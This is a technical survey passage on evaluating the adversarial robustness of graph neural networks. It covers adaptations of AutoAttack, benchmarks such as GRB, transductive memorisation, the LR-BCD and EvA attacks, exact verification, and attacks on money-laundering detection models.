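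Gosch and colleagues seem to have published the only study that runs APGD on graph neural networks (GNNs), and nobody seems to have published a run of the full AutoAttack on one. They kept Croce and Hein's settings but used APGD for poisoning, so the attack had to backpropagate through training. They made this manageable by studying infinitely wide networks, which train in the same way as a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier. They ran the attack to check a robustness certificate. The test used synthetic graphs with 200 nodes and two classes, and the attacker could alter a fifth of the labelled or unlabelled nodes.

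At small budgets, the share of predictions that survived APGD was close to the share that the certificate proved robust, so the true share of robust predictions must be close to both. The gap widened at larger budgets. Gosch and colleagues attribute this to approximations in their certificate, though a weaker attack would also widen the gap.

Other studies use ordinary PGD on features. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) compares it with random noise on a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up the features of each node's neighbours:

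| Attack on GIN's features | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, scale 0.5 | 67.8% | 50.1% | 72.8% |
| Random noise, scale 1.0 | 54.5% | 45.1% | 67.3% |
| PGD, 15% budget | 61.4% | 44.1% | 70.6% |

The stronger noise did more damage than PGD on two of the three graphs. This would be a clear sign that the PGD attack had failed if both had the same perturbation budget, but the paper measures the two budgets on different scales. AutoAttack avoids this ambiguity by giving all its attacks the same budget.

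### Injected nodes and the Graph Robustness Benchmark

An attacker who can't alter existing nodes may still be able to add new ones, such as fake accounts. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) introduced GRB, which has public leaderboards for this threat model and for one in which the attacker modifies existing edges. GRB is the closest graph equivalent of RobustBench.

GRB limits the number of injected nodes, the number of edges each may have and the range of their features. An example in its software allows 20 nodes with 20 edges each and features between −0.9 and 0.9. That range equals an L-infinity budget of 0.9 around a node whose features are all zero, so unmodified APGD could optimise the features. It couldn't choose the edges, because each edge is still either present or absent.

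The leaderboards use only black-box attacks. The attacker knows the graph but not the model or its defence, so they compute the attack on a surrogate model and transfer it to the target. The table shows results for the largest graph, which has 659,574 nodes. The second column gives the average accuracy of the ten best models, and the third gives the accuracy of the top-ranked model, a graph attention network with adversarial training.

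| Injection attack | Average of ten models | Top-ranked model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.65% | 67.93% |
| FGSM | 65.87% | 68.00% |
| PGD | 65.86% | 68.01% |
| Random | 65.75% | 67.72% |
| SPEIT | 64.36% | 68.04% |
| TDGIA | 60.81% | 67.69% |

PGD did slightly less damage than random injection, and the top-ranked model was slightly more accurate under PGD than under no attack at all. PGD was therefore a poor test here, despite its reputation as a strong attack on image models. TDGIA, an attack designed for injection, was much stronger on average but lowered the top-ranked model's accuracy by only 0.24 percentage points. Either adversarial training made this model very robust to injected nodes or none of the attacks transferred to it. A white-box attack would help distinguish these explanations, but the leaderboard doesn't include one.

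Averages over the whole test set also hide large differences between nodes. Zheng and colleagues divided the test nodes into three groups by number of edges. TDGIA lowered the ten models' average accuracy from 59.12% to 52.44% on the nodes with the fewest edges, but only from 73.67% to 73.17% on those with the most.

GRB ranks models by a weighted average instead of by worst-case accuracy. It sorts a model's accuracies from lowest to highest and gives the i-th one a weight proportional to 1/i². With the six rows above, which include accuracy without an attack, the strongest attack gets about 67% of the weight and the next strongest 17%. For example, TAGCN kept 57.24% accuracy under TDGIA after adversarial training, but its weighted score was 59.82%. The score therefore overstates robustness even against GRB's own attacks, and adding a useless attack can raise it.

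White-box injection attacks can do far more damage than black-box ones. In *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks* (2023), they made the accuracy of all the baseline models collapse, but the paper's own model, HANG-quad, did about as well as it had under black-box attacks. HANG-quad may be robust, or the white-box attack may have failed because the model's gradients were misleading. AutoAttack guards against misleading gradients by including Square Attack, which doesn't use them. A graph version of Square Attack would need a different pattern of changes, because a node's features aren't laid out in a grid as pixels are.

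### Few classes and shared targets

AutoAttack's strongest member on most image networks is APGD with the targeted difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which aims at nine wrong classes in turn. The targeted DLR needs at least four classes, and several standard graphs have few, according to the dataset statistics in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*:

| Graph | Classes | Wrong classes to target with DLR |
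|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 3 | None, since the loss is undefined |
| Chameleon, Squirrel | 5 | 4 |
| Citeseer | 6 | 5 |
| Cora | 7 | 6 |
| OGB-arXiv | 40 | 9 of 39 |

Six targets are enough on Cora because they cover every wrong class. On PubMed, an evaluator could use the untargeted DLR, which needs only three classes, or the plain margin.

Choosing target classes is harder when one attack has to fool many nodes. For an image, the evaluator runs nine targeted attacks and keeps whichever succeeds. In a global graph attack, one node may be easiest to push towards class 2 and another towards class 5, but both changes have to be made in the same graph. On Cora, 100 nodes with six possible targets each would have 6^100 combinations of targets. An untargeted margin loss avoids this choice by using whichever wrong class scores highest for each node at each step of the attack.

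### Steps and projections for edges

APGD's habit of starting with large steps and shrinking them carries over to edges. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) runs PGD on edges for 400 iterations with a step size of

0.1 · Δ / √t

at iteration t, where Δ is the number of flips allowed. With a budget of 400 flips, the step starts at 40 and falls to 4 by iteration 100 and 2 by iteration 400. For PR-BCD, which searches random blocks of edges, the paper's attack runs 400 iterations, returns to the best one and continues from there for another 100 with shrinking steps. APGD likewise returns to its best point whenever it halves the step. But the schedule for edges depends only on the budget and the iteration number, whereas APGD checks whether the loss is still improving. Nothing about edges seems to rule out such a check.

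Keeping the best point needs more care, because a graph with fractional edges can have a higher loss than any valid graph. An attack could round to whole edge flips at each checkpoint and store the most damaging valid graph. This would require extra runs of the model, though far fewer than the search itself.

The shared budget rules out the sign step as well as the pixel-by-pixel projection. Suppose an attacker may make one flip, and three candidate flips have gradients of 5, 1 and 0.1 and probabilities that all start at zero.

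| Type of step | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient, step size 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| Full gradient, step size 0.2 | (1, 0.2, 0.02) | (0.9, 0.1, 0) |

The sign step discards information about which flip matters most. This does no harm on an image under an L-infinity budget, because each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change.

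The gradient-free Square Attack has an equivalent for edge flips, at least when the attacker targets one node at a time. Mujkanovic and colleagues used a brute-force attack that tries every flip involving the target or one of its neighbours. The number of model runs grows with the product of the budget, the number of nodes and the target's degree. For a budget of four and a target with four neighbours on Cora-ML, that comes to roughly 45,000 runs, compared with the Square Attack's 5,000. Brute force was their most effective local attack, and PGD and Nettack rarely beat it. For a global attack with hundreds of flips, trying every pair of nodes before each flip would take too long.

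### Worst-case scoring under a shared budget

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its attacks succeeds. This is fair because each image has its own budget. The same rule works for local graph attacks, where each target node gets a separately altered graph, but it fails for global attacks.

Take ten test nodes that a model classifies correctly, and let the attacker flip two edges in total:

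| Attack | Edges flipped | Nodes misclassified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 70% |
| B | 3 and 4 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| A and B, merged node by node | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1 to 6 | 40% |

Merging the successes gives 40% but needs four flips, twice the budget. Even four flips might not achieve it, since the changes can interfere with each other. The evaluator has to choose one whole graph, so the correct result is 60%. The true robust accuracy may be lower, because flipping edges 1 and 3, for instance, might fool five nodes, but the evaluator can't report 50% without finding such a graph. The 60% is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas the 40% could be below the true figure and make the model look less robust than it is.

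The same problem can arise even if every node has its own feature budget. Attack A might raise a feature of node 7 to fool node 1, while attack B lowers it to fool node 2. Both changes are within node 7's budget, but no single graph can contain both.

An ensemble helps less when attacks are scored on the whole graph. A weak attack on images still helps if it breaks a few images that the others miss, but a global graph attack helps only if it produces the most damaging graph overall. AutoAttack also saves time on images by dropping those that an earlier attack has broken. The evaluator can't drop broken nodes in the same way, because the next attack starts again with a full budget and has to fool those nodes itself.

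To score global attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues kept the altered graph that caused the most errors at each budget, whichever attack had produced it. They also considered graphs made for smaller budgets, since a graph with 50 flips is allowed when the budget is 100. The resulting curve of accuracy against budget never rises.

They summarised the curve by the area between it and the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges. They stopped where the two meet, because beyond that point the best defence is to discard the graph. For local attacks, they used the whole area under the curve. On average, these areas were 40% smaller under adaptive attacks than under non-adaptive ones. This does not mean that accuracy fell by 40 percentage points.

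### Stored graphs as a first check

Mujkanovic and colleagues also published the altered graphs from their attacks as a "robustness unit test". Designers can run a new defence on these graphs, without writing an attack, and check whether any removes its advantage over an undefended model. One such graph is enough to refute the claim of robustness. Testing against evasion takes only one run of the model per graph.

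They based this proposal on how well the global attacks transferred between models. In 15 of 16 cases, the strongest attack on a model was the one designed for it, but an attack designed for another model often came close. Graphs made to fool ProGNN transferred especially well.

Passing this test is weak evidence of robustness. An adaptive attack breaks SVD-GCN, but SVD-GCN would still pass part of the test if it were new and the collection had no graphs designed to attack it. The best attacks on SVD-GCN mostly add edges to nodes that already have many, while GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC are unusually vulnerable to deleted edges, so no single set of edge flips is likely to work against every defence. AutoAttack computes new changes for each network it tests, whereas a stored graph is always a transfer attack. Designers can also tune a defence to a fixed collection, even unintentionally.

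### Where a standard edge test stands in 2026

The case for an ensemble is at least as strong for graphs as for images, because the best attack varies so much. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* measured how often a single flip changed a correct prediction of an ordinary graph convolutional network (GCN). On Cora, PR-BCD succeeded for 32.1% of targets and Nettack for 29.6%. On Squirrel, where linked nodes often belong to different classes, PR-BCD succeeded for 69.9% and Nettack for 1.9%. An evaluator who ran only Nettack would have judged the GCN almost perfectly robust on Squirrel.

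The benchmark also includes a naive attack that picks edges using node degrees and features, without gradients or a surrogate model. On defended models, it was the strongest of the seven evasion attacks in 19 of 45 settings on graphs whose linked nodes usually share a class. The more sophisticated attacks had mostly been computed on other models, so its success probably reflects their poor transfer more than masked gradients. An evaluator could add this attack to a test with almost no extra computation.

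For now, researchers put together their own sets of attacks. Guerranti and colleagues ran PGD, PR-BCD, the greedy variant of PR-BCD, and random flips. Hou and colleagues largely followed the PGD recipe from Mujkanovic and colleagues. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, published in May 2026, still calls for standardised evaluation. It points out that GRB covers neither poisoning nor attacks on chosen target nodes.

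A fixed test would also have to handle different kinds of graph. Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, attacked models that look for money laundering in networks of bank transfers. Two accounts often exchange many payments, and an adjacency matrix merges these into one entry, so existing edge attacks can't alter one payment without altering the others. Heijmans and colleagues therefore rebuilt PGD and PR-BCD around a table with one column per payment.

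The attacker redirects payments to other accounts. Each payment has a probability p of being redirected and a probability for each possible new destination. If p is 0.6 and two accounts have destination probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the search treats the payment as going 40% to its original recipient, 42% to the first account and 18% to the second. The projection keeps the sum of all the p values within the budget. Finally, the attack samples several complete networks and keeps the one on which the model detects crime worst. It measures detection by how the model ranks all the cases together, so there are no separate successes to merge.

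These changes concern what an attacker may alter, and a test's designers could set them once for each type of graph. It is harder to design a standard test for defences that filter edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to switch such filters off by hand, and a fixed ensemble of attacks can't do that for a defence its designers have never seen. A gradient-free attack could work around the filter, but the brute-force version is practical only for one target node at a time.

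## Stronger search and stricter test conditions for graphs, 2023 to 2026

A graph model can keep high accuracy under a direct attack without being robust. The test nodes may have been available during training, or the attack's search may have been poor even though the gradients were usable. Since 2023, researchers have found both problems in standard tests.

### Memorising the test graph

Most graph benchmarks are transductive, which means that the model trains on the whole graph and lacks only the labels of the test nodes. In an evasion test, the attacker then alters this same graph. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* describes a trivial way to pass such a test:

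1. Train any graph neural network (GNN) in the ordinary way, and store a copy of the training graph.
2. At prediction time, ignore the graph supplied and use the stored copy.

If the network is 82% accurate on the unaltered graph, it stays 82% accurate under every attack at every budget. If it also has the lowest possible ordinary error, this trick optimally solves the min-max problem of adversarial training. But the trick would fail as soon as a new node joined the graph.

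No published defence does this openly, but training can have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues combined adversarial training with self-training, in which a first model predicts the missing labels on the clean graph and a second model trains on those predictions. The second model therefore learns what the first predicted for each test node before any attack. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* tested the two methods separately and found that self-training produced most of the gain in robustness, while adversarial training alone sometimes reduced it.

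GPRGNN, a more flexible network, took this much further. It computes scores from each node's features, then mixes in the scores of nodes up to ten steps away, with a learned weight for each distance. After self-training and adversarial training against a very strong attack, its accuracy on Cora stayed almost constant even when the attacker changed a large share of the edges, because the network had learned to ignore the edges and recall a prediction from each node's features.

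An inductive test prevents this by removing the validation and test nodes before training and adding them back for evaluation. The paper lists eight earlier works on adversarial training for GNNs, all of which used transductive tests.

The flaw matters less for models that don't exploit it. In *Poisoning × Evasion*, Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023) attacked an ordinary graph convolutional network (GCN) on Cora with PR-BCD, the gradient attack that searches random blocks of edges. Under evasion, accuracy was 41% in the transductive test and 42% in the inductive one. Under poisoning, it was 46% in the transductive test and 68% in the inductive one, presumably because the attacker in the inductive test has to alter the training graph before the test nodes are in it.

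Erdogan and colleagues also combined poisoning and evasion, using half the budget before training and half afterwards. Accuracy fell to 35% in the transductive test and 30% in the inductive one. On PubMed, accuracy was 41% under evasion alone, 12% under poisoning alone and 3% under the combination, so testing the two attacks separately can underestimate the damage.

### Adversarial training on unseen nodes

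Adversarial training still helped in inductive tests, at least for a network that could adjust how much it relied on a node's neighbours. The table gives each model's accuracy on Cora-ML under PR-BCD attacks run directly on that model. The attack budgets are relative to the number of edges at the test nodes.

| Model | No attack | 10% budget | 25% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.5% | 57.4% | 38.0% |
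| GPRGNN, ordinary training | 83.5% | 61.9% | 46.6% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 82.5% | 73.5% | 69.0% |

On Citeseer at the 25% budget, adversarial training raised a GCN's accuracy only from 38.0% to 43.8%. GPRGNN with adversarial training reached 64.3%, about 12 points more than Soft Median, which had been the most robust defence under adaptive evasion attacks.

### A budget for every node

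A budget set for the whole graph lets the attacker concentrate changes on a few nodes. Even a 5% budget on Cora-ML allows hundreds of edge flips, while most nodes have fewer than three edges, so the attacker can replace the entire neighbourhood of many nodes. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* found that when PR-BCD caused a node to be misclassified, it had often added or deleted more edges at that node than the node originally had.

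Such large changes can alter the correct answer as well as the prediction. If an attacker replaces all of a paper's citations, the graph may no longer indicate that the paper belongs to its original class. Counting the new prediction as an error then underestimates robustness. Fort raised the same objection about image perturbations of 8/255. Unlimited local changes can also cause problems in training. On a small social network, GPRGNN trained against them learned to almost ignore the edges, but it continued to use the edges when the changes were limited for each node.

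Locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent (LR-BCD) adds this limit to PR-BCD. Each node's budget is normally half its number of edges, rounded down. PR-BCD's projection subtracts the same amount from every flip probability, so it can't enforce a separate limit for each node. LR-BCD instead goes through the candidate flips from the highest score to the lowest. It accepts a flip in full if it fits within the total budget and the budgets of both its nodes, and otherwise keeps only the fraction that fits.

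Suppose the total budget is two flips and each node may take part in only one. The candidates are A–B with a score of 0.9, A–C with 0.8 and D–E with 0.5. An attack with only a total budget would choose the first two. LR-BCD chooses A–B, skips A–C because A has no budget left, and then chooses D–E. Its final selection contains only whole flips, so it needs no random rounding.

At the 25% budget on Cora-ML, the GCN's accuracy was 48.5% under LR-BCD and 38.0% under PR-BCD. LR-BCD's threat model allows fewer changes, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that it searches less well. Rounding down also gives a node with one edge a budget of zero, so the attacker can affect it only through changes elsewhere in the graph.

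### An evolutionary search

Zügner and colleagues had found that the gradient can be wrong even about whether a single edge flip helps the attacker. Combining flips adds another problem, because two flips that each lower the loss can raise it when made together. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) reports such pairs on Cora-ML.

The EvA attack uses a genetic algorithm instead of gradients, whether it targets many nodes or just one. It keeps a population of candidate attacks, each a list of edge flips within the budget, and repeatedly recombines the best.

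1. Create the first lists at random. Every flip must involve at least one of the nodes under attack.
2. Apply each list to the graph, run the model and record its accuracy on those nodes.
3. Keep the lists that leave the lowest accuracy. To choose parents for new lists, draw a few at random and take the best of them.
4. Combine two parents by joining the first part of one list to the last part of the other.
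5. Replace some flips at random. Each new flip must involve a node that the model still classifies correctly.
6. Repeat from step 2, and finally return the best list.

For example, cutting the lists (1–5, 2–7, 3–9) and (4–6, 2–8, 5–9) after the first flip and joining the start of the first to the end of the second gives the new list (1–5, 2–8, 5–9). Every list is a valid attack, so EvA has no fractional edges to round. It also needs no surrogate loss when it attacks many nodes, because it minimises accuracy directly.

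On average, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points more than the best earlier attack. The table gives a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML in an inductive test, with budgets again relative to the edges at the test nodes. The last two columns are for attacks with a limit on each node.

| Budget | PR-BCD | EvA | LR-BCD | EvA with local limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.4% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 75.1% |
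| 5% | 66.5% | 53.0% | 71.1% | 60.2% |
| 10% | 58.5% | 42.0% | 64.4% | 56.1% |
| 20% | 47.2% | 35.4% | 57.4% | 52.9% |

An earlier genetic algorithm, from 2018, had been much weaker than gradient attacks. At the 10% budget, it left accuracy at 76.9%. Better random replacements alone reduced this to 68.8%, and scoring the lists by accuracy instead of cross-entropy alone reduced it to 48.3%. Both changes together gave EvA's 42.0%. Most of the improvement came from the score, which fits Geisler and colleagues' finding that cross-entropy makes attacks waste flips on nodes that are already misclassified. But PR-BCD already used their tanh margin loss, so the choice of loss can't explain all of EvA's lead over it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suspect that PR-BCD gets stuck in local optima.

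EvA's advantage over PR-BCD was smaller on two graphs of Amazon products. On the photo graph with a 1% budget, PR-BCD reduced accuracy to 84.3% and EvA to 80.4%. On the computer graph, the figures were 77.3% and 72.9% with a 1% budget. With a 10% budget they were 62.0% and 60.1%, a difference smaller than the variation between EvA's runs.

When the target is a single node, accuracy is either 0 or 1 and can't guide the search, so EvA uses the tanh margin as its score. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked nodes of Cora-ML one at a time, with up to ten flips each. PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two, so at least 14 of the 16 nodes that had seemed robust were not. With only one flip, PR-BCD did better. A single flip has no others to interact with, and the gradient is often good enough to choose it.

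### More compute did not reveal the missed errors

Running an attack for longer is a standard way to check that it has converged, but it can't detect a search that is stuck. PR-BCD would have passed this check. Akhondzadeh and colleagues enlarged its block from 500 to 4 million node pairs and, separately, ran it for more steps, but it hardly improved. Erdogan and colleagues had also found diminishing gains from larger blocks. EvA, however, kept improving with a larger population and more iterations. An evaluator who gave PR-BCD a larger block or more steps would have seen little change and might have concluded that few errors remained to be found.

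Most earlier accuracy figures for global evasion attacks on graph models come from PGD, PR-BCD or similar gradient attacks. They are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, but EvA's results suggest that some are more than ten points too high. The choice of attack can also change the gap between models. At a 15% budget on Cora-ML, a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, was about 13 points less accurate than a GCN under PR-BCD. Under EvA, the gap was 28 points, and the graph attention network's accuracy was 9.4%.

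Soft Median still looked relatively robust. EvA needed a budget of at least 20% to push Soft Median's accuracy below that of a network that ignores the edges, but only around 5% for many other models, including some designed to be robust.

EvA also has trouble on large graphs, which have far more possible flips. On OGB-arXiv, a citation graph with 169,343 nodes, it left accuracy at 66.9% with a 1% budget, slightly higher than the 66.3% left by PR-BCD. Splitting the target nodes into groups and attacking each group with its share of the budget lowered accuracy under EvA to 61.1%, and also made PR-BCD stronger.

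EvA needs only the model's outputs, so it can attack defences whose filters block the gradient. In a future ensemble of graph attacks, it could fill the role that the gradient-free Square Attack has in AutoAttack. The ensemble's designers would first have to fix EvA's population size, mutation rate and several other settings for every model.

### Which nodes and which models to attack

The choice of target nodes can distort results even when the search works well. Studies of attacks on single nodes usually follow Nettack's selection of 40 targets: the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest and 20 at random. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, a May 2026 comparison based on over 453,000 experiments, also chose targets by their number of edges. Each test used the ten correctly classified nodes with the most edges, the ten with the fewest, ten with large margins,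 ten with small margins and ten at random.

On undefended models, the attacks changed only 5% to 28% of the predictions for nodes with many edges. Nodes with few edges or small margins were much more vulnerable, so a test that includes few well-connected nodes makes models look fragile and attacks look strong. Part of this difference comes from the budget, because the benchmark allowed one to five flips for every node, which changes a much smaller share of a large neighbourhood. Mujkanovic and colleagues used local budgets that grew with the number of edges, so their results are not directly comparable.

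An attack's success also depends on how the target model was trained. Many studies attack a model with fixed settings, whereas a practitioner would choose the settings that give the best validation accuracy. Tuning the settings this way changed the success rate of SGA, an attack that uses a simpler linear model, by about 15 percentage points on average when SGA poisoned a graph isomorphism network. Tuned models were generally more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer, but sometimes less vulnerable on PubMed.

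The benchmark's naive attack was the strongest of seven against defended models in 18 of 45 poisoning settings, almost as often as in the evasion tests. On OGB-arXiv, only the naive attack, PR-BCD and SGA finished within the 120-hour limit. The table shows the share of GraphSAGE's correct predictions that each of these three changed by evasion. GraphSAGE is a network that processes a node's own features separately from its neighbours'.

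| Flips per node | Naive attack | PR-BCD | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 20.7% | 40.7% |
| 2 | 27.3% | 24.7% | 56.0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 22.0% | 63.3% |
| 5 | 34.7% | 28.0% | 71.3% |

The naive attack beat PR-BCD at every budget above one flip. PR-BCD also did slightly worse with three flips than with two, although an attacker allowed three flips could still use the two-flip attack. That drop is small enough to be noise. Poor transfer is a likely reason for PR-BCD's weak results overall, because the evaluation attacked GraphSAGE with flips computed on another model.

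The benchmark used transductive tests, three years after the memorisation argument appeared. In its evasion tests, a defence may therefore have benefited from seeing the clean test graph during training. The poisoning tests don't have this problem because the model trains on the altered graph.

### Limited knowledge against full knowledge

The attackers in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* don't know the defended model. Such a test estimates what an outsider could do, and it can cover many models because nobody has to design an attack for each one. The benchmark found only a small difference between transferred and direct PR-BCD, so full knowledge of the model seems to add little.

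That comparison is weak evidence against adaptive attacks because it leaves out the gradient repairs that Mujkanovic and colleagues needed. EvA's results give another reason for caution. If PR-BCD misses many errors even on an undefended GCN, two versions of it can agree because both searches got stuck. This second objection is weaker for single-flip tests, where PR-BCD was the better attack.

An attacker with limited knowledge can still be strong. EvA doesn't need the model's weights or gradients, so someone who can repeatedly submit altered graphs and see the predictions could use it. The attack takes many queries, however, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues accept is unrealistic in some settings. A realistic threat model should therefore specify how many queries the attacker can make as well as what they know about the defence.

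### Exact answers for small networks

For a small GNN, a verifier can establish whether any allowed change alters a prediction. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents one called GNNev. It encodes the network and the attacker's budget as constraints, then uses a solver to check whether any permitted graph gives another class a score at least as high as that of the original class.

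GNNev saves time by starting at the last layer. It first calculates a range for every value in the network, then checks whether any values in those ranges could change the prediction. If none could, the node is robust and the verifier stops. Otherwise, it adds the constraints for the previous layer and checks again, because the network may be unable to produce those values together.

Suppose a node's margin is the average of its neighbours' values minus 0.25. The neighbours have values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the attacker may delete one edge. Deleting the edge to the neighbour with the highest value gives the lowest possible average, 0.30, so the margin can't fall below 0.05. The node is therefore robust to the deletion of any one edge, and no attack is needed to show this.

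In a test on three-layer networks with up to two deletions, GNNev decided every case within 40 seconds on Cora and 120 seconds on Citeseer. This test checked only whether one particular other class could overtake the predicted one. Checking every other class took longer, particularly for networks that use the maximum of neighbouring nodes' values and for budgets of five or more flips.

GNNev also found errors that an attacker could easily exploit. A fraud-detection model for a graph of Amazon users had username length as one of its input features. Changing only this length, within a range of 1 to 10, altered the prediction for 29.1% of the nodes tested.

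A verdict of "robust" covers only the edges the evaluator allows to change. Liu and colleagues allowed any existing edge to be deleted, but they allowed only a sample of the missing edges to be added, because the computation grows quickly with the number of candidates. They also limited each case to 300 seconds on one processor core. RobLight, a more recent verifier, is faster but handles only changes to edges.

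Exact verification could still measure how often a graph attack fails. An evaluator could run the verifier and an attack such as PR-BCD or EvA on the same small network, with the same permitted edges, and count the errors that only the verifier finds. Tjeng and colleagues made this comparison for PGD on handwritten digits. A high miss rate would be a clear reason to distrust the attack, though a low one would not prove that it works on large networks.

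### Redirected payments

In October 2026, Heijmans and colleagues published versions of PGD and PR-BCD for bank transfers, which show how much the threat model affects the result. They let the attacker change the recipient of a payment but not its sender. They first tested models on artificial networks of 8,192 accounts, where the task was to recognise 11 patterns associated with money laundering. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% when the model ranks every true case above every false one.

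Redirecting 10% of the payments with PR-BCD lowered the average score from 99% to 80%. Random redirection lowered it less. Scores for loops of five or six accounts fell below 60%. The score for the number of payments an account sends hardly changed, but redirecting a payment can't change that number, so this result isn't evidence that the model is robust.

The attacker may also want to avoid detection, so Heijmans and colleagues added a penalty for changing the number of loops of two or three accounts. A small penalty kept these counts much closer to their original values and weakened the attack by less than one point. A bank that monitored other statistics might still detect the attack.

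They then used a more realistic simulation from IBM, in which criminals could redirect only their own illegal payments, and only to other criminal accounts. Redirecting half of these payments lowered the detection score by up to a fifth of its original value, while redirecting 5% or less lowered it by less than 5%. When a large share of the payments was redirected, random redirection under the same rules lowered the score much less.

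On the artificial networks, adversarial training raised the average score under the 10% attack from 80% to about 88%, without noticeably lowering the score on unaltered networks. In the IBM simulation, it reduced the damage from PR-BCD to about what random redirection did to a defence without adversarial training. Both tests used inductive splits, so memorising the test graph can't explain the gain. But both training and testing used PR-BCD, and a different search such as EvA might find errors that PR-BCD missed.

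### How a new defence was tested in June 2026

Tests of new defences don't always include the attacks that earlier work recommended. *GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a network that compares linked nodes in several learned feature spaces. In each space, it drops neighbours whose similarity is too far from what is typical for that node. The network also learns a compact region for each class and can reject nodes that fall outside every region.

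GJDNet was tested against the min-max attack from Xu and colleagues, Nettack and random edge changes. Under the min-max attack, GJDNet was the most accurate of ten models on Cora, Citeseer and a graph of Amazon products at every budget up to 25%. The other models included Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN and RGCN, which had all done badly against adaptive attacks in 2022.

None of the three attacks was designed to get past GJDNet's filter. An adaptive attacker could look for new neighbours with typical similarities, which the filter would keep, much as linking nodes that share enough words can get past Jaccard-GCN. The filter also gives dropped neighbours a weight of exactly zero in part of the calculation, so a gradient attack might need changes to work properly. EvA would be a simpler first test, because Cui and colleagues have released their code and the attack needs only the model's predictions.
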